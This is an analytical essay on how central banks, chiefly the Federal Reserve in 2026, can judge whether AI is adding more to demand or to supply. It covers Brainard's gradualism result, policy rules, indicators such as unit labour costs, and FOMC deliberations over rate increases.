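In 1967 William Brainard, an economist at Yale, showed why a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by one percentage point. Each one-point increase in its interest rate lowers inflation by half a point on average, but the effect could be larger or smaller. If the bank wants to minimise the average squared distance from its goal, the best increase is:

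best increase = (desired effect ÷ average effect) ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of the effect ÷ average effect)²)

If the effect were certain, the bank would raise its rate by 1 ÷ 0.5, or two points. If the effect's standard deviation is 0.25, the bank should raise the rate by only 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6 points. A larger increase would bring inflation closer to the goal on average, but it would also magnify any mistake about the effect's strength.

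Brainard's result gives only limited support to the Bulletin's call for gradualism. It concerns uncertainty about what an interest-rate change will do, while Aldasoro and colleagues worry mainly about misjudging potential output and r*. If a central bank knows what a rate change will do but is unsure of the output gap, the same mathematics implies that it should act fully on its best estimate, because a smaller step wouldn't make the estimate more accurate.

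Central banks still have two reasons to make a smaller total change in the interest rate, though neither justifies spreading a given change over many meetings. First, the best estimate of the gap is usually smaller than the measured gap. If half of the typical variation in measured gaps is error, a bank that measures a gap of 2% should treat it as about 1%. Second, AI may have changed the effect of interest rates, since the companies building data centres hardly respond to them. Brainard's result does apply to uncertainty about that effect.

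### When small steps fail

Small rate changes work poorly if people start to expect higher inflation. Suppose expected inflation rises from 2% to 3% over six months, while the central bank raises its rate by half a point. Borrowers pay half a point more in interest but expect to repay in money that loses value a full point faster. The inflation-adjusted rate has fallen by half a point, so policy is looser even though the bank raised its rate.

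Musalem said in May that longer-term inflation expectations in the United States had been "creeping higher". He wants the Federal Reserve to restrain demand now and cut rates later if productivity gains lower inflation. If the Fed tolerated higher inflation in the hope of such gains, he argues, investors might demand higher long-term interest rates, which would reduce the investment that low rates were meant to encourage.

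Goolsbee's case against waiting draws on Chicago Fed simulations. In them, a central bank that reacts only once inflation appears ends up raising its rate more than one that follows r* from the start, at least when everyone correctly foresees the boom.

*Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) tests a common objection to early rate increases, that they would slow the adoption of AI and delay its benefits. In its model, firms have to train workers and reorganise before they gain from a new technology, as in the productivity J-curve. This investment adds to demand, so inflation rises at first. A central bank that responds aggressively to inflation reduces output and hours worked in the short run, but firms adopt the technology almost as quickly.

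Data on loans from large American banks also fit the model. Since early 2023, banks' lending commitments for investment have grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for the same banks' other borrowers, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. This is weak evidence about adoption, because firms that build data centres or make equipment are not necessarily the ones that have to reorganise their work around AI, and a boom in loan demand would raise both lending and interest rates.

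### Rules that need neither potential output nor r*

Milton Friedman and other monetarists had warned since the late 1940s that governments know too little about the economy to fine-tune it. They wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate, which requires no estimate of the output gap. But this rule works only if spending follows the money supply closely, and in the United States that link became unreliable in the 1980s.

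A more recent alternative keeps the interest rate as the instrument but sets only its change:

change in policy rate = 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × (output growth − potential growth)

Economists call this a difference rule. It adjusts the current interest rate, so it doesn't need an estimate of r*. It also uses the growth of potential output instead of its level, which avoids the largest errors of the 1970s.

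The benefit shows up when the rule is applied to the mistake officials made in 1970. They thought potential output was growing by 4.3% a year, when 2.8% was closer to the truth. If output grows by 2.8% and the inflation target is 2%, the policy rate stops changing when:

0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × (2.8 − 4.3) = 0, so inflation = 3.5%

That is still too high, but much better than the 8% that Taylor's rule could sustain with a six-point error in the output gap.

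The difference rule would raise rates too early after a deep recession, when output can grow quickly while millions of people are still out of work. It still needs an estimate of potential growth, which AI may be changing. If a central bank thought potential output was growing by 3% a year when the true rate was 2%, inflation would settle one percentage point above target. Under Taylor's rule, the same mistake would add another percentage point to the error in the output gap every year until the bank noticed.

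Williams favours policies that work reasonably well under many assumptions, because shifts in productivity growth are rare and hard to recognise. In practice, central banks can compare several rules and be more cautious when those that depend on potential output give different interest rates from those that don't.

### Gradual about what, and dependent on which data?

The Bulletin advises central banks to be gradual and data-dependent but does not say which data should count. If the Federal Reserve had relied on productivity statistics in 1996, it would have seen growth of 0.4% and probably raised rates. Greenspan gave more weight to prices, pay and profits, and he was right. In the 1970s inflation was also a better guide than official estimates of potential output, but policymakers too often explained it away. Both episodes suggest that a central bank should not disregard persistent evidence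 from prices because of an estimate of potential output, whether inflation is high or low.

History also supports gradual cuts more strongly than gradual increases. From 1996 to 1998 the Federal Reserve was slow to lower its rate as inflation fell, yet unemployment dropped to 4.5%. In the 1970s it was slow to recognise that policy was too loose, and correcting the mistake eventually took a severe recession. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the strong economy of the 1990s limited the harm from high rates. If AI were already destroying many jobs, waiting too long to cut could do far more damage than it did then.

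## Which indicators could separate the two forces

Stronger demand raises output and prices together, while stronger supply raises output and lowers prices. If restaurants serve more meals at higher prices, more people probably want to eat out, but if they serve more at lower prices, cooking has probably become cheaper. The test needs both output and prices because, as Money and Banking's *What Should the Fed Measure?* explains, a price change alone has four possible causes, since demand and supply can each strengthen or weaken.

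The July Bulletin doesn't include a checklist of indicators, and Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed said in February that "there is no matrix" for choosing which data to follow. Most of the indicators below therefore come from other sources or follow from economic theory.

### How economists build the test into models

Economists start with a statistical model that forecasts output and prices from their past values. When the forecasts miss, they attribute the misses to "shocks" to demand and supply, which nobody observes directly. Many different splits fit the data equally well, so economists keep only those that obey two rules, known as sign restrictions:

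- A positive demand shock must raise both output and prices.
- A positive supply shock must raise output and lower prices.

These rules still leave a lot of room. Suppose output is 1% higher than forecast and prices are 0.2% higher. One economist assumes that demand raises prices by 0.2% for every 1% it adds to output, so demand explains the whole surprise. Another assumes that demand raises prices by 0.8% for every 1% of output, and that supply lowers them by 0.4%. In that case demand and supply each added 0.5% to output:

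0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Both economists obey the rules, but the first thinks demand has grown by twice as much as the second does.

Read (2026) measured the size of this problem in practice in *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation*. When US inflation peaked in mid-2022, it was 7.7 percentage points higher than a model using data up to 2019 had forecast. Supply shocks could explain anything from 0.2 to 7.3 percentage points of that gap. Studies that give a single figure rely on an additional assumption to choose it.

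The rules work better for products whose prices and quantities are closely related. For food that farms both produce and consume, the two almost always move in opposite directions, so Read could attribute 23.9 to 25.1 percentage points of that category's 28.4% inflation in March 2022 to supply. But in about 80% of the 136 spending categories he studied, the correlation between price and quantity surprises was weaker than 0.4.

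The San Francisco Fed publishes a simpler split every month. *Supply- and Demand-Driven PCE Inflation* explains that the bank's economists forecast the price and quantity of each category of consumer spending from the previous ten years of data. If both turn out higher than forecast, or both lower, they label the category demand-driven. If one is higher and the other lower, they label it supply-driven. If either is very close to its forecast, they label it ambiguous.

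This method gave no clear answer in 2026. *Kevin Warsh and the core PCE decomp* (Kirchner, 2026) reports that the supply-driven and demand-driven parts of core inflation were almost the same size in April. Money and Banking found that the ambiguous part of overall inflation had also risen sharply by May.

### Why AI is a hard case

In the foresight case, people expect AI to raise supply, so they add to demand before any extra supply arrives. The sign test would correctly indicate strong demand, but it could not show whether extra supply was coming.

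The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) simulates what happens if the expected gain never comes. Growth in output and investment drops abruptly while inflation stays high. A model with sign restrictions would probably classify this as an adverse supply shock, like an oil shortage, even though the cause is that people learned their expectations were wrong.

The model may misclassify even a productivity gain that has already arrived. Musalem explained in May that if people expect faster productivity growth to persist, their extra spending can outweigh the fall in firms' costs. Output and prices would then rise together, and the model would attribute the increase to demand even though supply had improved.

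The models also treat demand and supply shocks as unrelated events. A single AI project can cause both, because a data centre adds to demand during construction and to supply once it opens. If both effects arrive in the same quarter, output jumps and prices barely move.

The San Francisco Fed's split has other limitations. It classifies only surprises, to leave out slow changes such as technological improvement. If AI lowers costs gradually, forecasts will come to include much of the decline, and the split will not count that part as supply-driven. The split also covers only consumer spending, so it excludes servers and data centres. Technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

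Errors in measuring quality can reverse the result. In the earlier example, a subscription rises from $10 to $13 a month, and better features justify $2 of the increase. If the number of subscribers stays the same, the official figures show a 30% higher price and an unchanged quantity. With a full quality adjustment, the price would be 10% higher and the quantity 18% higher, which is the pattern of strong demand.

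Sign restrictions also separate AI-related demand from other demand poorly, since both raise output and prices. *Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (2026) deals with a similar problem in metal markets by adding assumptions about how strongly each kind of demand affects economic activity. An economist could likewise assume that an AI boom raises chip prices far more than restaurant prices. This would help distinguish the two kinds of demand, but only if the assumption were right.

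### Ten indicators

Economists can measure demand and supply separately instead of inferring both from output and prices. In *Demand versus Supply*, Lansing (2025) used vacancies per unemployed person to measure demand and an index of supply-chain pressure to measure supply. He found that demand was the main force behind US inflation from 2020 onwards and supply was the main reason for low inflation in the decade after the 2008–09 recession. The San Francisco Fed's split of inflation into demand and supply components gave similar results. Vacancies may be a worse guide to demand now if unemployed people lack the skills that AI has made valuable.

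The table applies the same idea to AI. The delays are for US data and run from the end of the month or quarter.

| Indicator | If demand leads | If supply leads | Delay | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit labour costs | Rise faster | Slow down or fall | 5 weeks, then revisions | Also slow when workers lose bargaining power |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | Flat | Rises for several years | About 6 weeks, then revisions | Effort is a guess, and reorganisation hides early gains |
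| Trimmed-mean inflation | Rises | Falls | 2–4 weeks | Leaves out large price rises even if they last |
| Services inflation | Rises | Falls, especially in office services | 2–4 weeks | Official rents lag the market by about a year |
| Capacity use | Rises towards its limit | Steady while output grows | About 2 weeks | Covers factories, mines and utilities, not offices |
| Delivery times | Lengthen | Normal or shorter | A few days | Wars and strikes also lengthen them |
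| Profit margins | Widen as prices rise | Widen as costs fall, then narrow | About 2 months | Can widen in both cases |
| Inflation expectations | Drift up | Steady or lower | Days, or none for markets | Respond to petrol prices |
| Inflation-adjusted bond yields | Rise | Rise if investors expect lasting gains | None | Can rise in both cases |
| Productivity in industries that use AI | Little change | Rises most where firms use AI most | 3 months to over a year | Busy firms also look more productive |

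Aldasoro and colleagues make related comparisons of export prices and productivity growth in the Bulletin, but they don't present these as tests for setting interest rates. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* comes closer, proposing that the Federal Reserve track unit costs where firms use AI most, hiring in exposed occupations and the share of working hours in which people use AI. It also recommends naming in advance which evidence would matter most, which would make it harder for officials to pick figures that suit their views.

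Three of the ten rows depend on output per hour, so an error in measuring output could make all three wrong at once. If AI changes how strongly inflation responds to costs, as Lenzu thinks it may, past relationships will also be a poor guide to what each reading means.

### Unit labour costs and their revisions

Unit labour costs are probably the best starting point, because they combine pay and productivity in one figure that bears directly on prices. Suppose hourly pay rises by 4%:

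- If output per hour rises by 1.5%, unit labour costs rise by about 4 − 1.5 = 2.5%.
- If output per hour rises by 3%, they rise by about 4 − 3 = 1%.

If other costs grow at the same pace and firms keep their margins steady, prices also rise by about 2.5% or 1%. With a 2% inflation target, the first result is a reason for higher interest rates and the second a reason for lower ones.

A data revision can turn one result into the other. Suppose statisticians first report that output grew by 4% and hours worked by 1%, so productivity, or output per hour, grew by 3%. A few months later they lower output growth to 2.5%. This reduces productivity growth to 1.5% and raises growth in unit labour costs from 1% to 2.5%. A central bank that cut its interest rate in response to the first report would have relied on a figure for productivity growth twice as high as the revised one.

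Revisions to hours matter less because unit labour costs equal total pay divided by total output, which does not depend on hours. In March 2026 the BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters but left output unchanged. This raised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 to an annual rate of 5.2%, but did not by itself lower unit labour costs.

Statisticians revise pay estimates too. They first estimated that in early 2026 productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8% and unit labour costs at 2.3%. Quartz (2026) reported that they later cut the productivity figure to 0.3%. That change alone would have raised the figure for unit labour costs by half a point, but it fell to 1.8% because they also cut their estimate of pay growth by about a point.

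The figures for the third quarter of 2026 were revised even more. On 5 November the official estimate was that unit labour costs had fallen at an annual rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Five weeks later the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised this to a fall of 2.0%. Changes over four quarters are steadier, and the same revision moved four-quarter productivity growth by only 0.3 percentage points.

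A central bank also has to look at pay and productivity separately. If pay rises by 2.5% and productivity by 1.5%, unit labour costs grow by only 1% because pay growth is weak, not because technology has improved.

### Profits, and who uses AI

The investment manager State Street notes that firms may keep the gains from lower costs as profit, pay them out in wages or use them to improve quality. Margins are therefore most useful alongside prices. Wider margins suggest strong demand if prices are rising, and lower costs if price growth is slowing.

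Steady profit margins can also be informative. In early 2026, Axios quoted Scott Helfstein of the fund company Global X saying that firms had mostly absorbed higher costs without losing margin or raising prices much. If that was true of the whole economy, firms must have become more efficient or saved on something else. Greenspan reasoned similarly in 1996, but he used national figures rather than one investor's note.

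The most direct evidence of extra supply would be rising productivity in industries that use AI but don't sell it, such as insurance, accounting and law. The software industry's figures are a poor substitute, because Carollo and colleagues found that companies developing AI models already account for a noticeable part of its output.

The share of working hours in which people use AI could give an earlier indication of how soon supply might grow, though heavier use does not prove higher output. Americans used AI in 1.3% to 5.4% of their working hours in late 2024, and experts expect about 18% by 2030, according to Money and Banking.

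### How widely prices are rising

A trimmed mean is an average that leaves out the largest and smallest price changes. Suppose ten products have equal weights, and their prices change by −6%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 26%. The ordinary average is 4%. Without the −6% and the 26%, it is 2.5%, so the ordinary average is higher because of one product's 26% increase. If all ten prices had risen by 4%, both averages would be 4%, and a shortage of one product could not explain the increase.

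A trimmed mean helps distinguish chip shortages from strong total demand because shortages affect few consumer prices, while strong demand affects many, although energy costs can also affect many prices. It can understate inflation when a few prices are rising very fast. If computer and software prices kept rising by 20% a year, the trimmed mean would leave them out every month, even though buyers would be paying more and more.

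Lansing and Shapiro (2026), in *Measuring Inflation Shock Momentum*, measure breadth differently, by looking for sustained runs of surprises in more than 100 spending categories. Their index is the share of spending on categories with a run of upward surprises minus the share on categories with a run of downward ones. If AI began to lower costs across many services, the index might fall before average inflation changed much.

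Services inflation is worth examining separately because services depend heavily on local wages and less on imports, so tariffs and chip prices affect them less directly. The San Francisco Fed's *PCE Inflation Contributions from Goods and Services* tracks their contribution to inflation every month. Axios reported that early in 2026 Goolsbee called the lack of improvement in services inflation a "troubling flag". Persistent services inflation is hard to reconcile with large productivity gains in office work, though rents and medical care can hide falling prices in other services.

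### Expectations and bond yields

Surveys ask households, firms or professional forecasters how fast they think prices will rise. Analysts can estimate investors' expectations by comparing two kinds of government bond. If an ordinary ten-year bond yields 4.5% a year and one that compensates its owner for inflation yields 2.1%, investors would earn the same on both if inflation averaged 2.4%. The estimate is approximate because the gap also includes a payment for the risk that inflation turns out higher.

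Neither measure can separate demand from supply directly. They are more useful as a warning that people have begun to doubt the inflation target, which would make a rate error harder to correct. In mid-2026, Musalem saw longer-term expectations drifting up, but PIMCO thought they were still well anchored. PIMCO pointed out that the University of Michigan had changed its survey's methods, which made the recent rise there hard to interpret, and that several other surveys showed no comparable increase.

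Inflation-adjusted yields are an even weaker test. Euronews (2026) described two camps of investors. One expects AI to lower inflation and so allow lower interest rates, while the other expects the investment boom to use up savings and push up long-term yields. But lasting productivity gains would also raise r*, and yields with it, so higher yields don't show which camp is right.

Yields can still show what has changed. If ordinary yields rise by 0.6 percentage points and inflation-adjusted yields rise by 0.5, investors mostly expect higher real returns or stronger competition for savings. If ordinary yields rise by the same amount but inflation-adjusted yields rise by only 0.1, investors mostly want more protection against inflation.

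### Three sets of readings

The table shows three invented economies. All have an inflation target of 2%, and output in each has grown faster than expected.

| | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in hourly pay | 4.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth in unit labour costs | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
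| Growth in adjusted TFP | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Trimmed-mean inflation, a year ago and now | 2.4%, 3.1% | 2.6%, 2.0% | 2.7%, 2.7% |
| Delivery times | Longer | Normal | Longer |
| Profit margins | Wider | Steady | Much wider |

In economy A, demand is almost certainly the stronger force. Firms are paying more for each unit of output, waiting longer for supplies and raising many prices. A war or a strike could also lengthen delivery times and raise prices, but it would normally reduce output. The central bank has good reason to raise its interest rate.

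Economy B has become more efficient, and steady margins suggest that firms are passing the savings on to customers. The central bank can let output grow, but it should be more careful about cutting its rate, because r* may have risen too.

Unit labour costs grow as slowly in economy C as in B, but there are two possible explanations. People may simply be working harder during a boom, in which case output per hour will weaken when they tire or orders slow. Or firms may have begun to gain from AI, but reorganisation is hiding part of the gain and firms are keeping the rest as profit. The central bank would learn more by watching whether productivity holds up when orders slow and whether competition starts to bring prices down. Until it has that evidence, inflation of 2.7% is a poor basis for cutting rates. The American figures for late 2026 look most like economy C.

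### Different countries need different indicators

In a chip-exporting country such as Korea, the basic test works best on exports. If export prices and volumes rise together, foreign demand is growing. If volumes rise while prices fall, new factories have probably added to supply. Aldasoro and colleagues find that AI-related export volumes have risen but that higher prices explain much of the growth in the value of these exports, which fits strong demand.

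The Korean central bank also needs to know how much of that income people spend in Korea. Services inflation, house prices and pay outside the chip industry would help show this. National profit margins and unit labour costs could mislead the bank, because a few chip makers can earn huge profits and pay large bonuses while other firms' costs hardly change.

Multi-country models can help separate foreign shocks from domestic ones. *A Structural Matrix Autoregression Framework for International Spillovers* (2026) assumes that a shock abroad very probably moves output and prices at home in the same directions as abroad. That seems reasonable for an American investment boom that raises demand for Korean chips. The assumption could fail if American companies learned to run AI with far fewer chips, since higher supply in the United States would then reduce output in Korea.

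In a country that imports its AI equipment, import prices, the trade balance and the exchange rate are more useful indicators than domestic capacity use and delivery times, because foreign factories make the servers. More expensive equipment can also raise prices and discourage investment, which looks like an adverse supply shock even though strong demand abroad caused it.

Falling services prices are also harder to interpret in a developing economy that imports AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models such an economy. When firms use AI to replace workers, wages fall, people buy fewer local services and the relative prices of those services drop. A central bank could mistake the price drop for a sign of higher productivity unless it also looked at wages and employment.

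The United States needs the widest set of indicators, because it designs chips, imports most of its AI equipment and has many households whose wealth depends on AI shares. Consumer spending and data-centre spending minus imports measure demand there better than total investment does. On the supply side, a Census Bureau survey of 1.2 million businesses measures AI use every two weeks, but nobody can yet link the answers to the same businesses' prices, staff numbers and output, according to Money and Banking.

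## How central banks read the evidence in 2026

At the start of 2026, several Federal Reserve officials still expected to cut interest rates. By the end of October, almost all Fed officials expected to raise rates further, although their new chairman had argued that AI would lower inflation. Demand from AI contributed to the change, but energy prices and tariffs probably mattered more.

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the rate, has 19 participants, 12 of whom vote at any one time. The minutes of each meeting come out three weeks later. They don't name the speakers, and they use words such as "a few", "several", "some", "many" and "most" instead of numbers, so readers can tell only roughly how common a view was.

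### Warsh's case for lower rates

In a newspaper article in December 2025, Kevin Warsh predicted that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force" and urged the Federal Reserve to drop its forecast of stagflation, according to MNI's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*. If firms can produce more with the same workers and equipment, the economy can grow faster without extra inflation, and the central bank has more room to cut interest rates. President Trump, who also wanted lower rates, then chose Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve from May 2026.

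At the Fed's January meeting, several participants expected higher productivity to bring inflation down, though most were more cautious, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*. Trading Economics' *Fed Split on Need for Rate Cuts* (2026) reports that several also thought further cuts would be appropriate if inflation fell as they expected, while some raised the possibility of increases. Almost all supported leaving the rate at 3.50–3.75% for the time being.

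Figures from the spring make Warsh's argument look stronger than it did in December. US output per hour had grown by about 2.4% a year over the previous three years, and average hourly earnings rose by 3.4% in the year to May. These figures imply that unit labour costs were growing by only about 1%, so wages were not the reason inflation was above 2%. A supporter of lower rates could add that the Federal Reserve cannot reopen a shipping route or remove a tariff, and that higher rates might discourage the investment that raises productivity. Waiting for firm proof is also risky, because productivity figures can be wrong, as they were in the mid-1990s.

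But in 2026 much of the gain seems to have gone to profits instead of lower prices. The argument also holds only if AI has added more to supply than to demand.

### Why his colleagues disagreed

Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed called the present only a "cousin" of the 1990s, when high productivity growth was a reason not to raise rates rather than a reason to cut them. In February Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, warned of periods when demand would outrun supply. MNI found that many committee members expected a lasting productivity gain to raise the neutral rate (r*).

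In May Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed called himself an optimist about AI but found the data inconclusive on whether productivity growth had moved to a lasting higher rate. But he considered the pressure on demand "real", because he could see it in data-centre construction, orders for electricity and memory chips, and spending by people who owned AI shares.

Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* reports that two colleagues made related points that month. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed was also "bullish" on AI, but companies told her they hadn't yet seen the productivity gains. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, noted that companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data-centre investment, so much of the demand was still to come, though she thought it was already raising the prices of chips, software, construction labour, electricity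 and water. Economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected most sectors to wait another two years for notable productivity gains from AI, longer than they had expected in January.

These replies are strong on timing but weaker where they depend on whether AI caused the recent productivity growth. Higher output per hour holds costs down just as well if it comes from better warehouses or a reshuffled workforce. The cause matters mainly for how long the gains will last. An official who discounts the current gains because AI didn't produce them could underestimate potential output and keep rates too high.

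### From a hold to a rise

The committee left its rate unchanged at every meeting from January to July, raised it by a quarter of a percentage point in September and paused in October. The table covers the meetings Warsh has chaired.

| Meeting | Target range afterwards | Vote | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 June | 3.50–3.75% | 12–0 | none |
| 28–29 July | 3.50–3.75% | 9–3 | Hammack, Kashkari and Logan, for a quarter-point rise |
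| 15–16 September | 3.75–4.00% | 12–0 | none |
| 27–28 October | 3.75–4.00% | 10–2 | Cook and Hammack, for a higher rate |

The Federal Reserve (2026) surveyed market participants before the April meeting, and they typically still expected two quarter-point interest-rate cuts over the following year. By late July, investors saw about a one-in-three chance of an immediate increase.

**June.** The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, June 16–17, 2026* (2026) record that participants generally blamed tariffs, supply disruptions from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and demand from AI investment for the rise in inflation. On AI specifically:

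- Many expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity.
- Most thought that if the economy grew faster than its potential, partly because of AI investment, inflation could become more persistent.
- Some expected AI to reduce costs and inflation eventually, but only after a delay.

The Federal Reserve's staff were less worried about overheating. They forecast that GDP would grow at about the same pace as potential output in 2026 and only slightly faster in the next two years, helped by strong productivity growth. Many officials thought the right interest rate at the end of the year would be within the current range or slightly below it, while many others thought it would be higher. But they agreed to drop a sentence from their public statement in which they had hinted at cuts.

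The Federal Reserve's July meeting opened on the day the BIS economists published their Bulletin, and officials debated the same problem. The *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026) show that several participants thought AI had so far affected only a few categories of consumer prices. Several others thought it was already raising prices more broadly by adding to total demand, or soon would. A few said it was too early to know which view was right. Some again expected productivity gains to lower inflation, but they disagreed about how long that would take.

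Several participants also relayed local reports of strong demand for electricians, machinists and engineers near AI projects, with notable pay rises. Several observed that the mass layoffs many had feared from AI had not happened. Those who wanted to raise rates immediately cited price increases across many goods and services, rather than AI, and a few argued that a small rate rise now could prevent a steeper and more costly series later.

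The Fed's September vote to raise the rate was unanimous, but officials had different reasons. According to Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026), some wanted to stop energy and other shocks from spreading to more prices. A group more worried about inflation wanted to restrain demand. Many described a higher rate as insurance against stronger-than-expected demand or new supply shocks. A couple supported the increase because they thought the neutral rate had risen.

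Warsh voted for the rise despite months of pressure from Trump to cut. He cited a strengthening economy, inflation above target and geopolitical "hot spots", and said the committee had removed "a dose of accommodation", according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). He did not cite AI as a reason, though AI investment had helped strengthen the economy. Most participants thought another increase would probably be appropriate before the end of the year. But Rugaber (2026), in *Fed minutes*, quotes Jefferson as saying soon afterwards that officials' judgement "may take more time".

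The committee then paused in October. *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a few of those who supported the pause found it a close call. Some participants wanted to raise the rate at once. Several were comfortable waiting because investors already expected increases in December and in 2027. Lenders charge more for mortgages and business loans as soon as investors expect higher rates, so borrowing had become more expensive even without an increase in October.

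Officials were more worried about AI than they had been in July. Many observed that demand from the AI buildout was still straining supply and raising the prices of technology-related consumer goods, and several saw the pressure spreading to industries that data-centre construction doesn't directly affect, as Lichtenberg reported. Almost all thought further rate increases would probably be appropriate.

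Warsh had not given up his view of productivity. *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (Dow Jones, 2026) describes productivity growth as "strong", as the June and July statements had. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh added that high-tech companies were leading a surge in investment, that inflation was too high, and that the Federal Reserve had to keep price rises in some sectors from spreading. He was "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight. He seems to have ended up voting to raise rates while still believing that AI will lower inflation later, which is a consistent position.

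### How much of the decision was about AI

At each meeting, Federal Reserve staff attributed higher inflation to past tariffs, higher energy prices and AI, but they never published an estimate of how much each contributed. In September they linked AI only to higher prices for technology-related consumer goods, according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026).

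Taylor's rule gives a rough idea of AI's weight in the September decision. The staff put core PCE inflation in August at 3.2%, using a statistical method that was about to take effect. Suppose r* is 1% and the output gap is zero, which fits an unemployment rate close to what officials consider its long-run level. The rule then gives:

1 + 3.2 + 0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 4.8%

Earlier in the year Goldman Sachs attributed about 0.3 percentage points of core PCE inflation to AI. Without those 0.3 points, the result is:

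1 + 2.9 + 0.5 × (2.9 − 2) = 4.35%

Both results are above the range the committee chose, even after its increase, so the case for raising rates did not depend on AI's direct effect on prices. That effect is also close to the limit of what statisticians can measure. The change of method alone lowered the staff's estimate of core inflation from 3.4% to 3.2%.

How long officials expected the tariff and energy effects to last mattered much more. If they thought 0.7 points of core inflation would fade without action, they could treat underlying inflation as 2.5%. The rule would then give 3.75%, the top of the old range and the bottom of the new one. In June most participants could still imagine these pressures fading soon. By October a "vast majority" worried that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI construction wore off (Rugaber, 2026,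 *Fed minutes*). This worry was about price-setting habits after more than five years of high inflation, and officials would have had it even without an AI boom.

The same arithmetic shows that AI's effect on supply could not by itself have justified leaving rates unchanged. With inflation at 3.2%, the rule gives about 3.6%, the middle of the old range, only if the output gap is −2.4%. To create that gap, AI would have had to raise potential output by 2.4% without adding to demand. That would take almost five years at half a percentage point a year, a reasonable guess for the coming decade. A smaller gain would be enough if part of the inflation was temporary.

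AI may have had a larger influence through total demand, which the 0.3 points do not include. If data centres and shareholders' spending had pushed output half a percent above potential, the rule would give a rate a quarter of a point higher, equal to the whole September rise. But estimates of so small a gap are too uncertain to show whether this happened.

The votes provide little evidence that AI's effect on demand is stronger than its effect on supply, because officials use much the same figures as outside economists and raised rates for several reasons at once. Past forecasting mistakes have also made them wary. Several noted in July that repeated supply shocks had delayed the return to 2% inflation they had forecast. A committee with that record might sensibly choose higher rates as insurance, even if it thought either effect was equally likely to be the stronger.

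### The argument before the December meeting

The committee's last meeting of the year was due on 8–9 December. Investors thought a rise of at least a quarter point was almost certain, and the remaining dispute was about how fast to raise rates.

Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, wanted the committee to consider raising rates by half a point. By his figures, core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5% over the previous three months, above the staff's estimate of 3.1% for the year to September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The AI Inflation Paradox* (2026). He also thought firms had become more willing to pass on their costs because they believed customers would accept price increases of about 3%. Daly shared that concern. Musalem called for several rate increases before the spring of 2027. John Williams of the New York Fed opposed a larger step and told Axios,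 "I don't think the situation calls for dramatic action."

The willingness to raise prices that Waller noticed among firms in November would be a change. In June several participants had heard that firms were reluctant to raise prices for fear of losing customers, and in July a couple reported that firms were accepting lower margins. But these reports came from business contacts, and they don't fit the sharp rise in corporate profits per unit of output. If firms as a whole were already widening their margins, the willingness Waller noticed may not be new.

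He also argued that when investors know more increases are coming, they raise market interest rates in advance and do some of the central bank's work. Warsh avoids giving guidance about future rates because he thinks it ties the committee to a path. Waller concluded that a committee that says little about its plans has to raise rates in larger steps. The BIS economists' advice to be both gradual and data-dependent is therefore in tension. Small steps restrain demand quickly only when people expect more of them, and a central bank that waits for each month's data can't promise more.

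Waller and Musalem mainly risk setting rates too high. Rates work slowly, so increases made this winter would slow the economy most in late 2027 and 2028. By then energy may be cheaper and AI may have added to supply, or the boom may have ended. In July several participants discussed the possibility that AI would disappoint, causing share prices and consumer spending to fall. The staff found that the extra return investors could expect from shares over bonds was the lowest in recent history outside the dotcom bubble. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 65% of recent US growth to AI investment, though he says the figure would be smaller after subtracting imports. With growth so dependent on one kind of spending, the economy could weaken quickly.

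Williams's approach limits the size of either mistake, but it would leave the rate too low for longer if inflation is as broad as Waller thinks. Warsh's original position carries the greatest risk of a rate that is too low, because it relies on future supply to offset inflation that already exists. On the evidence available in November, a rate that is too low looks more likely than one that is too high, because core inflation was more than a percentage point above target and unemployment was low, while the gains from AI were still mostly forecasts. The case for half a point was much weaker. Pay was growing slowly, most participants judged wage growth to be broadly consistent with 2% inflation, and Jeffrey Roach of the brokerage LPL Financial expected consumer price inflation to improve materially in November and December.

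### Why Europe and Korea face different risks

The European Central Bank raised its rate in June, three months before the Federal Reserve, and again by mid-September. The euro area has much less AI investment than the United States, its households gain less from AI shares, and its economy was weak early in the year. If AI demand were the main reason central banks raised rates in 2026, we would expect the Federal Reserve to have moved first.

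Energy explains the order better. Retail energy and producer prices rose sharply across Europe after the war began, and the European Central Bank cited continued pressure from the Middle East conflict when it raised rates the second time. Philip Lane expected little early inflation from AI.

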